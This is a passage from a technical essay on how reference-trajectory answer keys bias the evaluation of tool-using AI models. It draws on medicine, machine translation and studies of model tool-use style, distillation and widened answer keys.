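where ρ is the correlation between their errors. The term with ρ also adds to the share of tasks that both models solve. When pairs of models judged whether statements were true, Gorbett and colleagues found average correlations between about 0.25 and 0.42, depending on how they read the models' judgements and whether the models came from the same family.

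If ρ = 0.3 for both X and Y, the share of tasks that X and the reference both solve rises from 0.855 to 0.875, and the share for Y rises from 0.720 to 0.756. X's score becomes 0.535 and Y's becomes 0.683, and the original values of *e* are now possible. Y's lead grows from 13 to 15 points because the same correlation adds more overlap for a model whose success rate is closer to 50% than for one that rarely fails.

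X solves 95% of the tasks and the reference solves 90%, so at least 5% of all tasks are ones that X solves and the reference fails, however correlated their results are. An agreement score gives X no credit for these tasks, even though they are where the new model improves on the old one.

### Imperfect standards in medicine

Medical researchers face a similar problem because they often have to judge a new diagnostic test against an older one that makes mistakes. Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, pointed out that treating the older test as perfect makes the new one look worse than it is. One of their examples was computer diagnosis, whose error rate looks too high when researchers take a physician's diagnosis as correct.

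Their formula for two tests both giving a positive result has the same structure as the agreement formula:

P(both positive) = θ(1 − β₁)(1 − β₂) + (1 − θ)α₁α₂

Here θ is the share of people with the disease, β₁ and β₂ are the tests' false negative rates, and α₁ and α₂ are their false positive rates. One term covers people whom both tests classify correctly, and the other covers people whom both misclassify. Hui and Walter showed that researchers can estimate both tests' error rates without a perfect standard if they have data from two populations with different disease rates.

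There is an important difference between a diagnosis and a trajectory. A diagnosis is either positive or negative, so two correct tests always agree and *s* is 1. Two wrong tests also always agree, which under independence makes *e* equal to 1 − p. The agreement formula then becomes

A = q·p + (1 − q)(1 − p)

This score rises with *p* whenever the reference is right more than half the time. X would score 0.86 and Y 0.74, which ranks them correctly. When errors are independent, an imperfect standard can lower a better diagnostic test's score, but not below that of a worse test. This doesn't hold for tool calls, because two correct trajectories can differ.

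In medicine, an imperfect reference can distort the ranking of diagnostic tests mainly when errors are not independent. Menten and Lesaffre (2015), in *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies*, simulated two tests compared with the same imperfect reference. The estimated difference between the tests was strongly biased only when one test's errors correlated strongly with the reference's and the other's did not. The closest parallel in tool use is comparing a model related to the reference model with an unrelated one.

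The medical corrections do not transfer easily. Hui and Walter considered it reasonable to assume independent errors for tests with unrelated bases, such as an X-ray and a blood test. Language models that learned from much of the same text are more like two versions of one blood test. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* compared correction methods and found that all of them performed poorly when the test and the reference were dependent. The methods also would not estimate *s*, so evaluators need people to check a sample of runs.

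### The precedent in machine translation

Machine translation is a closer precedent, because a sentence usually has many good translations. Researchers have long scored systems with BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with a reference. *BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent* (Freitag, Grangier and Caswell, 2020) argued that standard references favour systems that write in the same style. Human translators tend to follow the word order of the original, so BLEU rewards systems that do the same and penalises more natural wording.

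Freitag and colleagues tested three English-to-German systems. One learned only from pairs of translated sentences. The other two also used ordinary German text to make their output more natural, through automatic post-editing or back-translation. The team then asked linguists to paraphrase the standard references as much as possible without changing the meaning, and scored the systems again.

| System | Human rating | BLEU, standard reference | BLEU, paraphrased reference |
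|---|---|---|---|
| Translated pairs only | 84.5 | 39.4 | 12.5 |
| With post-editing | 86.1 | 34.6 | 12.7 |
| With back-translation | 87.8 | 37.9 | 12.9 |

With the standard reference, the system that people rated lowest scored highest. Paraphrasing cut the scores by about two-thirds but put the systems in the right order. In the agreement formula, paraphrasing lowered *s* for all three systems and made it more equal across them. The comparison covers only three systems, and the gaps of 0.2 points are small, but it illustrates why unequal treatment matters more than low scores.

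Matching against a reference can still work well on average. *BLEUBERI* (2025) reports that BLEU scores based on model-written references agreed with human preferences almost as well as leading reward models, which are trained to predict those preferences. In the translation study too, scores against the standard reference ranked all 22 systems from a 2019 competition fairly well, with a 0.88 rank correlation with human ratings. Paraphrasing the reference raised the correlation only to 0.91.

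The problems were mostly among the top systems. People rated Facebook's system best, but it ranked sixth among their seven favourites when scored against the standard reference. The reversal condition explains why rankings are most easily reversed when models are close in quality. If one model solves 95% of tasks and another 93%, the worse one can get the higher agreement score with an *s* of 0.82 against 0.80.

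## Why do related models make the same tool calls?

Models from one developer often share training data and methods, which can give them the same tool-use habits. Distillation can also pass on habits from another developer's model. In April 2026, Yang and colleagues published direct evidence that models differ in tool-use style even when they solve the same tasks, and showed that distillation can transfer part of that style.

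### Separating free choices from required calls

To isolate a model's habits, Yang and colleagues separate the optional tools for each task from the mandatory ones, which every successful model called. If Tools(M, t) is the set of tools that model M called on task t, and M runs over the models that solved the task, then

mandatory(t) = ∩ Tools(M, t)

optional(t) = ∪ Tools(M, t) − mandatory(t)

The division between mandatory and optional calls is based on what models did, which is not always what the task required. If some models find a customer by email and others by name, both lookups count as optional, even though the task requires one of them. A pointless check counts as mandatory if every successful model makes it.

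Three measures then compare the runs of two models on the same task:

- **Agreement on optional tools** is the share of optional tools that both models called or both skipped.
- **Similarity of sequence habits** uses three rates: how often a model reads a record straight after changing something, how often it reads one straight before, and how often it retries a tool after an error.
- **Similarity in reusing outputs** uses the share of calls that take an input from an earlier result, the length of the longest chain of such calls, and the share of reused results that feed two or more later calls.

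For sequence habits and output reuse, each run becomes a list of three numbers. The similarity between two runs is the cosine of the angle between their lists, which is 1 if the numbers are in the same proportions. Action Graph Similarity (AGS) is the plain average of the three measures. It is named for a graph of each run in which points are calls and arrows show their order and the results they reuse.

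Leaving mandatory tools in the comparison makes models look more alike. For three models from other developers, it raised tool agreement with Claude by 12 percentage points on average. Gemini 3 Pro's agreement, for example, rose from 66.7% to 82.5%.

The output measure can miss large differences between runs because chain length dominates the cosine. Chain length can easily be 4 or 5, while the other two numbers can't exceed 1. For example, a run with a reuse rate of 0.8, a chain length of 4 and a fan-out rate of 0.3 is quite different from one with a reuse rate of 0.4, a chain length of 2 and no fan-out, but their similarity is 0.997. Low scores probably come mostly from tasks where one model reuses results and the other doesn't, because those tasks are scored as 0.

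### How closely 18 models resembled Claude

Yang and colleagues took 50 customer-service tasks each from airlines, retail and telecoms. They compared 18 models from eight providers with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in its thinking mode, in which it reasons at length before acting. Some of the 18 are the same model at different settings. The table shows eight of the 18.

| Model | Optional tools | Sequence habits | Output reuse | AGS |
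|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (no thinking) | 79.1% | 79.9% | 94.0% | 84.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (thinking) | 81.0% | 74.4% | 93.7% | 83.0% |
| Kimi-K2 (thinking) | 82.6% | 70.8% | 94.7% | 82.7% |
| GLM-4.6 | 80.4% | 71.9% | 88.7% | 80.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 75.9% | 74.6% | 88.0% | 79.5% |
| Kimi-K2 (no thinking) | 70.2% | 73.3% | 90.4% | 77.9% |
| GPT-5 | 71.3% | 69.4% | 87.7% | 76.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 77.5% | 62.7% | 74.5% | 71.5% |

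The two Claude models have the highest averages, as expected. Surprisingly, with thinking on, Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2 matched Claude Sonnet 4.5's choices about optional tools more often than Claude Opus 4.1 did, and more often than Sonnet 4.5 did with thinking off.

These percentages depend on which tasks are used. DeepSeek-R1 agreed with Claude on 78.3% of optional tools across all 150 tasks, but on only 71.0% in a subset of 50. Differences of two or three points between models therefore mean little. The gap between Kimi-K2 and GPT-5 is more reliable, at 11 points on all the tasks and 13 on the subset.

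### Kimi-K2 and GPT-5 on tasks that the models solved

The contrast is much sharper in a separate comparison of just Claude, Kimi-K2 and GPT-5. On tasks that both models in a pair solved, optional-tool agreement was 0.661 between Claude and Kimi-K2, 0.196 between Claude and GPT-5, and 0.143 between Kimi-K2 and GPT-5.

These three figures add up to exactly 1, which suggests that they cover only the choices where the three models differed. In each such choice, the models split two against one, so exactly one pair agrees. If so, GPT-5 was the odd one out in 66% of these choices, Kimi-K2 in 20% and Claude in 14%. The figures are therefore not comparable with the percentages in the table above, where optional tools come from a much larger group of models and most pairs agree by skipping a tool that few models use. The smallest counts that would give these shares are 37, 11 and 8, so the result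 may rest on as few as 56 choices.

One of the retail tasks was to exchange an item a customer had already received. Claude, Kimi-K2 and GPT-5 all succeeded. Claude and Kimi-K2 began by calling `find_user_id_by_email`, while GPT-5 went directly to `find_user_id_by_name_zip`. Yang and colleagues note that the task did not require the email lookup, and they see its use as a preference for redundant verification that Claude and Kimi-K2 share.

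If Claude's run had been the reference trajectory for this task, a strict match would have failed GPT-5 for skipping a lookup it did not need. More generally, if Claude's calls had been the answer key, Kimi-K2 would have gained points over GPT-5 on tasks both solved. This is an inference, because Yang and colleagues measured similarity, not benchmark scores.

The advantage could be large under strict match. Suppose a task has three optional tools, the choices are independent, and nothing else differs. At the agreement rates in the table, Kimi-K2 would match Claude on all three choices 56% of the time (0.826³), and GPT-5 would 36% of the time (0.713³). GPT-5 would then have to solve about 1.55 times as many tasks as Kimi-K2 to get the same score. The agreement rates only roughly approximate *s*, the chance that two correct runs match, because they also cover tasks that a model failed. Yang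 and colleagues do not report how many tasks each model solved, so we can't tell whether Claude's answer key would have reversed the ranking.

Agreement on optional tools counts a tool that both models skip as a match, but many agreement scores give partial credit only for reproducing the reference's calls and ignore extra ones. Under such a score, if GPT-5's run had been the reference for the item exchange and the other calls were the same, Claude and Kimi-K2 would have lost nothing for the additional lookup. GPT-5 would still lose credit for omitting that lookup if Claude's run were the reference. This scoring therefore favors models that check more than necessary.

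The resemblance between Kimi-K2 and Claude does not appear in every measure. On solved tasks, their sequence habits were slightly less similar (0.892) than those of the other two pairs (0.904 and 0.912), probably because successful runs leave little room for the order of calls to differ. On tasks that both models failed, Kimi-K2 agreed more often with GPT-5 (0.387) than with Claude (0.355), which does not support Yang and colleagues' description of the optional-tool pattern as stable on those tasks.

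### Training a model on Claude's tool calls

To see whether distillation can produce such similarity, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a small open model, on 200 Claude Sonnet 4.5 trajectories from the airline and retail domains. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. They then compared the fine-tuned model with Claude and with DeepSeek-R1, which had supplied no training data.

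| Similarity | To Claude, before | To Claude, after | To R1, before | To R1, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optional tools | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| Sequence habits | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.49 |
| Output reuse | 0.73 | 0.99 | 0.71 | 0.87 |
| AGS (average of the three) | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| Graph edit distance | 0.42 | 0.65 | 0.39 | 0.59 |

The model's AGS with Claude rose and its AGS with R1 fell, so the model did not simply become more like every capable model. The last row uses graph edit distance, the number of additions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one graph into another, converted into a similarity between 0 and 1. This similarity rose by 0.23 with Claude and by 0.20 with R1, so without R1 as a control, the rise with Claude could be mistaken for a resemblance specific to Claude.

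A plain graph distance can't distinguish learning a task from learning another model's habits, because it counts every call, including those the task requires. A model that learns to do customer-service tasks will make more of the required calls, which brings its graph closer to that of any competent model. Agreement scores also count required calls, so if a model's agreement with a reference rises after training, the score alone can't show whether the model has become better at the tasks or has learned the reference model's habits.

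AGS only partly avoids this problem. About two-thirds of the increase in AGS similarity to Claude came from output reuse. Similarity to R1 on output reuse also rose, so this part of the increase may mostly reflect better performance. The clearer signs of a change in style are the falls in similarity to R1, by 0.17 for optional tools and 0.14 for sequence habits. Agreement with Claude on optional tools rose by only 0.05, about as much as Kimi-K2's figure varied when Yang and colleagues changed the temperature. They do not say whether they tested the trained model on tasks outside its training data.

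The experiment makes it more plausible that distillation could raise a model's agreement score, as Liu and colleagues guessed for GPT-4.1-mini in the MCPEval study, but it is not evidence that OpenAI distilled that model.

In *AgentHabit*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) got a different result when they trained Google's Gemma 4 12B on trajectories from Claude Opus 5. They described each model by 23 habits, such as when it searches the web and whether it asks the user questions. Similarity to Claude was 0.604 before training, 0.601 after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.607 after a method that teaches a model to prefer Claude's trajectories to its own. Neither change was statistically significant.

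The results may differ because Song and colleagues tested the model on new everyday tasks and measured broader habits, many of which have little to do with choosing tools. Yang and colleagues measured tool use in the kind of customer-service work that the training examples covered. A model may learn which lookup Claude prefers in a shop's database without picking up Claude's habits elsewhere. If so, distillation would bias an agreement score mostly on tasks with tools similar to those in the training data.

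### Did Kimi-K2 learn its habits from Claude?

Yang and colleagues think that Kimi-K2 inherited behaviour from Claude. Kimi-K2's wording supports this to some extent, since both models tend to answer customers with words like "Excellent!" and "Perfect!", which no task requires. An LLM judge also rated Kimi-K2's replies as the most similar to Claude's among models from outside Anthropic. However, the judge's prompt included an instruction to look for signs of distillation, which may have influenced the scores.

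Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) also accused Moonshot of using more than 3.4 million exchanges with Claude to try to copy its abilities, including tool use. Anthropic competes with Moonshot and does not say which Kimi models, if any, Moonshot trained on these exchanges. Shen (2026) reported in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that researchers saw a lack of evidence for distillation claims about a later Kimi model.

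The similarity could also arise because both companies trained their models on similar customer-service exercises, or rewarded them for checking records before acting. Without thinking mode, Kimi-K2's agreement with Claude on optional tools was 70.2%, slightly below GPT-5's. Any similarity between Kimi-K2's and Claude's tool choices therefore seems to depend on that mode or on the training behind it.

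Yang and colleagues also repeated the analysis on 50 tasks with GPT-5 as the comparison model. Kimi-K2 was still more similar to Claude than to GPT-5, which they took as support for inheritance.

| Model | AGS with Claude | Rank | AGS with GPT-5 | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 (thinking) | 82.1% | 1 | 73.5% | 5 |
| Kimi-K2 (thinking) | 81.9% | 2 | 76.1% | 2 |
| GLM-4.6 | 79.6% | 3 | 76.5% | 1 |
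| DeepSeek-R1 | 77.9% | 4 | 70.1% | 6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (thinking) | 75.9% | 5= | 73.9% | 4 |
| Kimi-K2 (no thinking) | 75.9% | 5= | 74.9% | 3 |
| Doubao 1.6 (high) | 72.0% | 7 | 67.5% | 8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.2% | 8 | 67.9% | 7 |

The comparison is weak evidence that Kimi-K2 learned from Claude. All eight models were closer to Claude than to GPT-5, by 4.5 points on average, so GPT-5 may simply use tools in an unusual way. Kimi-K2's gap of 5.8 points is not much above that average, and R1, which Yang and colleagues used as the control in their training experiment, has a larger gap of 7.7 points.

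When GPT-5 replaced Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the comparison model, Claude Opus 4.1 fell from first to fifth and GLM-4.6 rose from third to first. This is evidence that the choice of comparison model matters. An evaluator who graded models by their resemblance to the comparison model could get either order, even though the models being graded had not changed.

### Family resemblance outside customer service

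Yang and colleagues' evidence on model families is thin. They report that pairs within a family scored 5.9 points higher on AGS than pairs from different families, but the comparison uses only three pairs. Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5 scored 87.2%, two DeepSeek models scored 86.7%, and the only pair from different families, R1 and Sonnet 4.5, scored 81.1%. Elsewhere they give 82.1% for the same two Claude models on what they describe as the same 50 tasks, an unexplained difference of 5.1 points that is almost as large as the family effect.

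In *Beyond Task Success* (November 2026), a much larger comparison, Liu, Tan and colleagues also found a family effect. They gave 27 models the same 27 tools and 191 tasks involving documents, spreadsheets, images, audio and code. For each pair of models, they took only the tasks both had solved and compared how the models divided their calls among the tools. They measured the difference on a scale from 0, for identical mixes, to 1, for mixes with no tool in common.

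The average distance was 0.379 for the 30 pairs of models from the same company and 0.446 for the 321 pairs from different companies. When the researchers shuffled the company labels 5,000 times, a gap this large almost never appeared. Of the 24 models that shared a company with another model in the study, 14 had a model from the same company as their nearest neighbour, compared with two or three expected by chance. Some of this similarity may come from the software connections that models from one provider share.

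GPT and Claude models used tools differently even on the 48 tasks that all ten of them solved. About 10 percentage points more of the GPT models' calls read files and documents, and about 15 points fewer ran code. *AcademiClaw (2026)* found an even wider contrast on a different set of tasks: 41% of Claude Opus 4.6's calls read files, while 74% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's calls ran shell commands. That comparison includes failed tasks, so some of the contrast may reflect differences in ability.

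Related models can still work very differently. In one task from *Beyond Task Success*, two OpenAI models both succeeded in auditing 32 receipts. GPT-6.1 Sol combined the receipts into four sheets and finished in 14 calls, while GPT-6.1 Terra ran text recognition on each receipt separately and made 50 calls. With Terra's run as the reference, Sol could match at most 14 of the 50 calls, a name match of no more than 28%.

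Song and colleagues also found that models in the same family do not always have similar habits. On their scale, where 1 means identical habits, models within the GPT-5.6, Qwen and Gemma families averaged between 0.91 and 0.93, compared with an overall average of 0.80. The Claude models averaged only 0.77, largely because Opus and Haiku behaved differently. Choosing a reference model from a company whose products are not being tested would therefore reduce the risk of favouring a related model, but it would not guarantee equal treatment.

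Tool-use style also depends on the software around a model. Yang and colleagues ran GPT-5 and Claude on 14 tasks in OpenHands, an agent framework whose instructions include "combine multiple actions" and "use efficient tools". Agreement on optional tools rose from 0.21 in the plainer framework used for the main study to 0.76 in OpenHands. The sample is small, but the increase is far larger than any difference between models in the main results. If an evaluator records the reference in one framework and runs the other models in another, the instructions will cause some of the mismatch.

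## Can the answer key be widened to accept every correct solution?

One remedy for differences in tool-use style is to store several correct answers for each task. A wider key raises *s*, the chance that a correct run matches a stored answer. To remove ground-truth bias, the key doesn't have to include every correct solution, but *s* must be about equal for all the models compared.

### How much does a single answer leave out?

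The clearest measurement comes from tool retrieval, the step of finding tools in a large library before a model calls them. Retrieval benchmarks usually store one combination of tools as the answer to each request. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Retrievers Are Underestimated*, searched for equivalents to the stored tools in Tool-DE, a benchmark with 7,360 requests. One request is for historical events on a particular calendar date. The stored answer is `QueryHistoryToday`, but four other tools in the library do the same job, and a search program got no credit for finding them.

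Their method, ToolEX, uses language models in three stages:

1. DeepSeek-V3.2 splits the request into steps, one for each tool in the stored answer, and describes each step without naming the tool.
2. For each step, the search model Qwen3-Embedding-4B picks the 20 closest tools in the library. GPT-4o-mini compares each one with the stored tool and accepts it if it performs the same operation and returns what the step needs.
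3. The software combines the accepted tools across steps, and Claude Sonnet 5 checks whether each combination covers the whole request.

The original key omitted at least one equivalent tool for 67.9% of the individual steps. With the wider key, the average request has 5.3 valid combinations, including the original. Zhu and colleagues called the benchmark with this wider key ToolEq and used it to rescore ten retrievers, the programs that search the library. The table shows NDCG@10, a score out of 100 that is higher when the right tools appear near the top of the first ten results. We averaged it over the benchmark's three groups of requests and calculated the gains before rounding.

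| Retriever | Original key | Wider key | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-Embed-4B (fine-tuned) | 52.0 | 57.1 | 5.1 |
| Tool-Embed-0.6B (fine-tuned) | 49.2 | 54.7 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 45.8 | 54.3 | 8.5 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-4B | 44.9 | 53.3 | 8.5 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | 42.7 | 50.2 | 7.5 |
| gte-Qwen2-1.5B | 42.2 | 47.8 | 5.6 |
| NV-Embed-v1 | 40.3 | 44.9 | 4.6 |
| BM25s | 39.4 | 45.4 | 6.0 |
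| e5-mistral-7b | 39.1 | 45.5 | 6.3 |
| GritLM-7B | 31.8 | 36.8 | 5.0 |

The eight general-purpose retrievers gained 6.5 points on average, and the top six places did not change. The two fine-tuned retrievers, which had trained on Tool-DE data, gained less than the Qwen3 models of the same size. Their advantage over those models fell from 6.4 to 4.5 points at the smaller size and from 7.2 to 3.8 at the larger, so 30% to 47% of the apparent benefit of fine-tuning disappeared. On requests about code, the larger fine-tuned model went from 2.1 points ahead to 0.3 behind. Part of what it learned seems to be which of several equivalent tools the benchmark had stored as the correct answer.

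Some of that shrinkage may come from how ToolEX chose candidates for the wider key. It used Qwen3-Embedding-4B, so tools that model ranked highly were more likely to enter the key. The three Qwen3 retrievers gained 7.5 to 8.5 points, while the other five general-purpose retrievers gained 4.6 to 6.3. The benefit of fine-tuning also shrank most at the 4B size, where the fine-tuned model is compared with Qwen3-Embedding-4B itself. It may instead be that better retrievers find more of the equivalents, but taking candidates from several unrelated retrievers would have made the comparison fairer.

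A wider key can also show that most of an improvement is real. Zhu and colleagues applied the same method to the retrieval of skills, which are packaged instructions for agents. A fine-tuned retriever led Qwen3-Embedding-8B by 24.4 points on the original key and still led by 21.0 on the wider one.

The 67.9% does not estimate how often a reference trajectory has a valid alternative. A retriever only ranks tools, while a model that calls them must also fill in arguments and use the results. Tool-DE's library also merges collections from many sources, so it contains many duplicates, while a small benchmark may have none. MCPEval's Airbnb domain, for example, has only two tools, which do different jobs. Trajectories can also differ in their arguments, call order and optional checks, none of which ToolEq covers.

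### Accepting different arguments

The simplest way to widen a key for tool calls is to list several accepted values for each argument. The best-known example is the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), which parses each call into a syntax tree, separating the function's name from its arguments, and then checks the arguments against the lists (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025). For a weather lookup, the list for `location` might contain "New York", "New York City" and "NYC".

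For some questions, the key hardly needs widening. In an example from Inspect Evals' *BFCL*, a user has a die with a 60% chance of landing on six and asks for the odds of exactly five sixes in 20 rolls. The stored call is `calc_binomial_probability(n=20, k=5, p=0.6)`, and it is hard to think of another correct one. Arora and colleagues tested two Qwen2.5 models on 100 of BFCL's single-call questions, using its accepted-value rules. Each model matched the key on 98%, so rejected valid alternatives can have lowered either score by at most two percentage points.

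Listing the accepted values for each argument separately can also make the key accept wrong answers. Suppose a user wants a room at 20°C. The key accepts 20 or 68 for the temperature and Celsius or Fahrenheit for the unit, since 68°F is the same temperature. It then also accepts 20°F, which is below freezing. To prevent this, the key has to list valid pairs instead of individual values.

When the answer is a number, accepting a range is often more practical than listing every correct value. *SpatialBench* (2025), a benchmark for analysing biological data, calculated each answer by several valid methods and set a tolerance wide enough to accept all the results. It then tested the tolerance on deliberately difficult cases, such as results that were off by one.

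Software can also normalise values by converting equivalent ones to a single form before comparing them. Fixed rules can turn "5 March 2027" into "2027-03-05". Names are harder, because "NYC" and "New York" are interchangeable in a free-text search but not in a field that takes only airport codes. *Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents* (2026) uses a language model for this decision. The model receives the user's request, the tool's documentation, the reference call and the call under test, and checks whether both calls use the same tool and would give the user the same result.

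Wider lists also make greedy pairing riskier, because more calls match several reference calls, and a call may be paired with a reference call that another call needs. Arora and colleagues report that the Berkeley leaderboard pairs calls greedily even though it uses accepted-value lists. Their own library, AuditKIT, avoids the problem.

### Requiring only the necessary order

Suppose an assistant has to search for a flight, search for a hotel and book one of each. Each booking needs an identifier from its own search, but the flight and the hotel don't depend on each other. Strict match accepts only the recorded order, but 4! / (2! × 2!) = 6 orders would work, because each search only has to come before its own booking.

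A key can allow all six by storing the calls as a graph, with an arrow from each search to its booking. Each call must come after all the calls that lead to it, and two calls with no path of arrows between them can run in either order. *PowerDAG* (2026), which describes a system for analysing electricity grids, uses this kind of graph. TRAJECT-Bench is less flexible. He and colleagues store a task's calls as either an unordered set or a single chain, but the trip needs a mixture of the two.

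Someone still has to decide which arrows are necessary. In their study of tool-use style, Yang and colleagues counted a data dependency only if a later call used a value that first became available in an earlier call's result. A date that appears in both calls does not count if the user supplied it.

Data dependencies are not the only constraints on order. A `checkout` call may take nothing from `add_to_cart`, but making it first would buy an empty basket. *ParaAgent* (2026), a study of making tool calls in parallel, therefore sorts the relation between two tools into four types:

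- The later tool needs a value that only the earlier one can supply.
- The later tool needs something that the earlier one created or changed.
- The tools often appear in this order, but the later one would work without the earlier.
- The tools are independent.

Only the first two types belong in a key. Reading a reservation before cancelling it is normally the third type, a habit, unless the airline's rules require it. A builder can't tell habit from necessity in a single recording, because both appear as one call after another. If the builder copies every arrow from the reference model's run, the graph will still contain that model's habits.

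### Listing several routes

A graph relaxes the order, but the model still has to make every call in it. To accept a different lookup or a skipped check, a key needs whole alternative routes. AuditKIT allows a reference to list several and scores each run against the route it matches best. The software chooses the route with the highest F1, which is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

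where precision is the share of the model's calls that match the route and recall is the share of the route's calls that the model made. All the other scores then use the same route. ToolEq instead takes the best result separately for each score, so a retriever's recall and its NDCG can come from two different combinations.

In the earlier flight cancellation example, the original reference finds the customer by email, reads the reservation and cancels it. The wider key accepts a lookup by email or by name, each with or without reading the reservation, which makes four routes. Every call in the table is assumed to have correct arguments.

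| The model's calls | Flight cancelled? | F1, one route | F1, four routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find by email, cancel | Yes | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Find by name, cancel | Yes | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Find by email, read, stop | No | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Find by name, read, stop | No | 0.4 | 0.8 |

A run that never cancels the flight can score twice as high as one that does when the answer key accepts only one route, but both successful runs score higher than both failures when it accepts four.

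However, the last row's score also doubles, even though that run still fails. Best-match scoring is generous because each added route gives a poor run another chance to resemble something in the key. Arora and colleagues call it "an optimistic measure" because the software picks the route after seeing the model's calls. Giving credit only for complete matches would solve this, since both failures would get 0, but so would a correct run that took an unlisted route.

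Lists of whole routes also grow quickly. Six independent yes-or-no choices produce 64 routes, even with the order fixed. Storing the choices themselves would be more compact, for example "either lookup, then optionally read, then cancel", but AuditKIT currently treats each alternative as a complete route.

### Pooling successful runs from several models

Writing out correct solutions by hand takes time, so a benchmark builder may prefer to run several models on each task and keep every successful trajectory. A tested model then gets credit for matching any of them. How much this helps depends on how different the reference models are.

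In the earlier example, Model X solves 95% of tasks and Model Y 80%, but X scored 0.57 and Y 0.68 against perfect references from a model whose style is closer to Y's. Adding a second reference model whose style is closer to X's can correct the order. If X's correct runs match the second model's references 85% of the time and Y's 60%, and matches with the two references are independent, each model's *s* becomes 1 − 0.40 × 0.15 = 0.94. X then scores 0.89 and Y 0.75. But if the second model always makes the same calls as the first, the scores stay at 0.57 and 0.68, so a second model from the same family may add little.

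Pooling several models' runs into the answer key works only if something other than the models' agreement confirms that each run succeeded. Suppose three models are each right on 90% of tasks, independently. If the builder stores all their runs without checking, the key will contain at least one wrong run for 1 − 0.9³ ≈ 27% of tasks.

A majority vote would take less work than that check. The builder would store only the trajectory that most of the models produced. With three independent models that are each right 90% of the time, at least two are right on 0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 97% of tasks. But voting discards valid alternatives. In the retail exchange that Claude, Kimi-K2 and GPT-5 all completed, the builder would store the email lookup that the first two used and count GPT-5's lookup as a mistake. If three models solve a task in three different ways, there is no majority.

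The 97% figure also assumes that the models err independently. If all three models fail on the same 10% of tasks and make the same wrong calls, the vote is right only 90% of the time, no better than one model. Kim and colleagues found that models often give the same wrong answers to multiple-choice questions, and that this is more common among accurate models, even after accounting for developer and architecture. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. Choosing the strongest model from each company therefore does not guarantee independent votes.

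Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that corrects for accuracy. The correction matters because two independent models that are each 90% accurate will give the same right answer on 81% of questions. Their measure is

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

where the expected agreement is that of two independent models with the same accuracies. A value of 0 means no more agreement than independence would produce, and 1 means complete agreement. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each group. The more accurate models had more similar errors. Harder questions produced only slightly more similarity, so difficulty does not seem to be the main reason.

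A vote among models can be unanimous and wrong. For the 160 questions that all 37 models failed, *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* measured the share of models that chose the most popular wrong answer. Random choice would give about 23%. The actual shares were spread fairly evenly from about 23% to 100%, and on some questions all 37 models chose the same wrong answer.

These studies all used multiple-choice questions. Models probably make the same mistake less often in tool calls, so a shared mistake should win a vote less often.

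An evaluator could also keep the recordings separate and check whether the ranking changes with the reference model, which tests for bias without trying to remove it.

### What do wider keys still miss?

No method of widening the answer key finds every correct solution. ToolEX looks for one replacement for each stored tool, so all its combinations follow the same steps as the original, and it cannot find a two-call solution where the reference has three calls. For the flight cancellation, it might find another lookup tool, but it would never find the route that skips reading the reservation. A pool of recorded runs can include such a route, but only if one of the reference models took it.

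An incomplete key can still rank models fairly if the missing solutions affect them equally. This is least likely when a model has an unusual style, because other models rarely record the solutions it uses. A new model may also find a solution that nobody thought of when writing the key, so the gaps could lower the scores of the best new models the most.

The model that approves alternatives can introduce its own bias. In ToolEX, GPT-4o-mini compares each alternative tool against the documentation of the stored tool. This gives it a concrete standard, but it also carries over any mistake in the original key. The stored tool always passes because it is compared with itself, and tools that share its fault can pass because they resemble it.

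A model that certifies answers without a stored reference answer may favour models like itself. Goel and colleagues had Qwen2.5-72B mark free-text answers from its own knowledge. It accepted 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, even though the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice versions of the questions, at 51% against 41%.

ToolEX's final check may also be too lenient. Zhu and colleagues explain that tools which share an identifier or a login token must come from the same platform, since one hotel service's booking number won't work on another. But in their published prompt, they instruct Claude Sonnet 5 to assume that such values pass between tools, with no need to verify this. Some of the 5.3 combinations per request may therefore not run.

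Zhu and colleagues did not run the tools to confirm they were equivalent, and people checked only part of the results. In a separate test on 568 ToolBench tasks, they gave an agent ToolEX's equivalents in place of the original tools. Its completion rate rose by 3.5 to 6.5 percentage points in each of six categories. Many of the equivalents evidently work, but a higher average does not show that each accepted combination is correct.

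People who review the runs that a key rejects can find scoring errors. For *Forethought* (2026), a study of programs that guide a model's reasoning, three experts spent about 89 hours reviewing the failures of every system tested, including those on the Berkeley leaderboard's multi-turn tasks. Some runs had reached the right state by another valid route, and others had lost credit only for formatting. The reviewers still counted a run as a failure if it made an unrequested change with real side effects. This kind of review can only raise scores, because it skips the runs that the key accepted. If the key is generous, those runs need checking too.

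## Can tool use be graded by what it achieves?

An outcome check tests what a model's calls achieved instead of comparing the calls with a stored list. In the earlier flight cancellation example, the two models make different sequences of calls but cancel the same reservation, so an outcome check passes both. Someone still has to specify the right outcome, and some benchmark builders derive it from a reference trajectory.

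### Comparing the final database with a target

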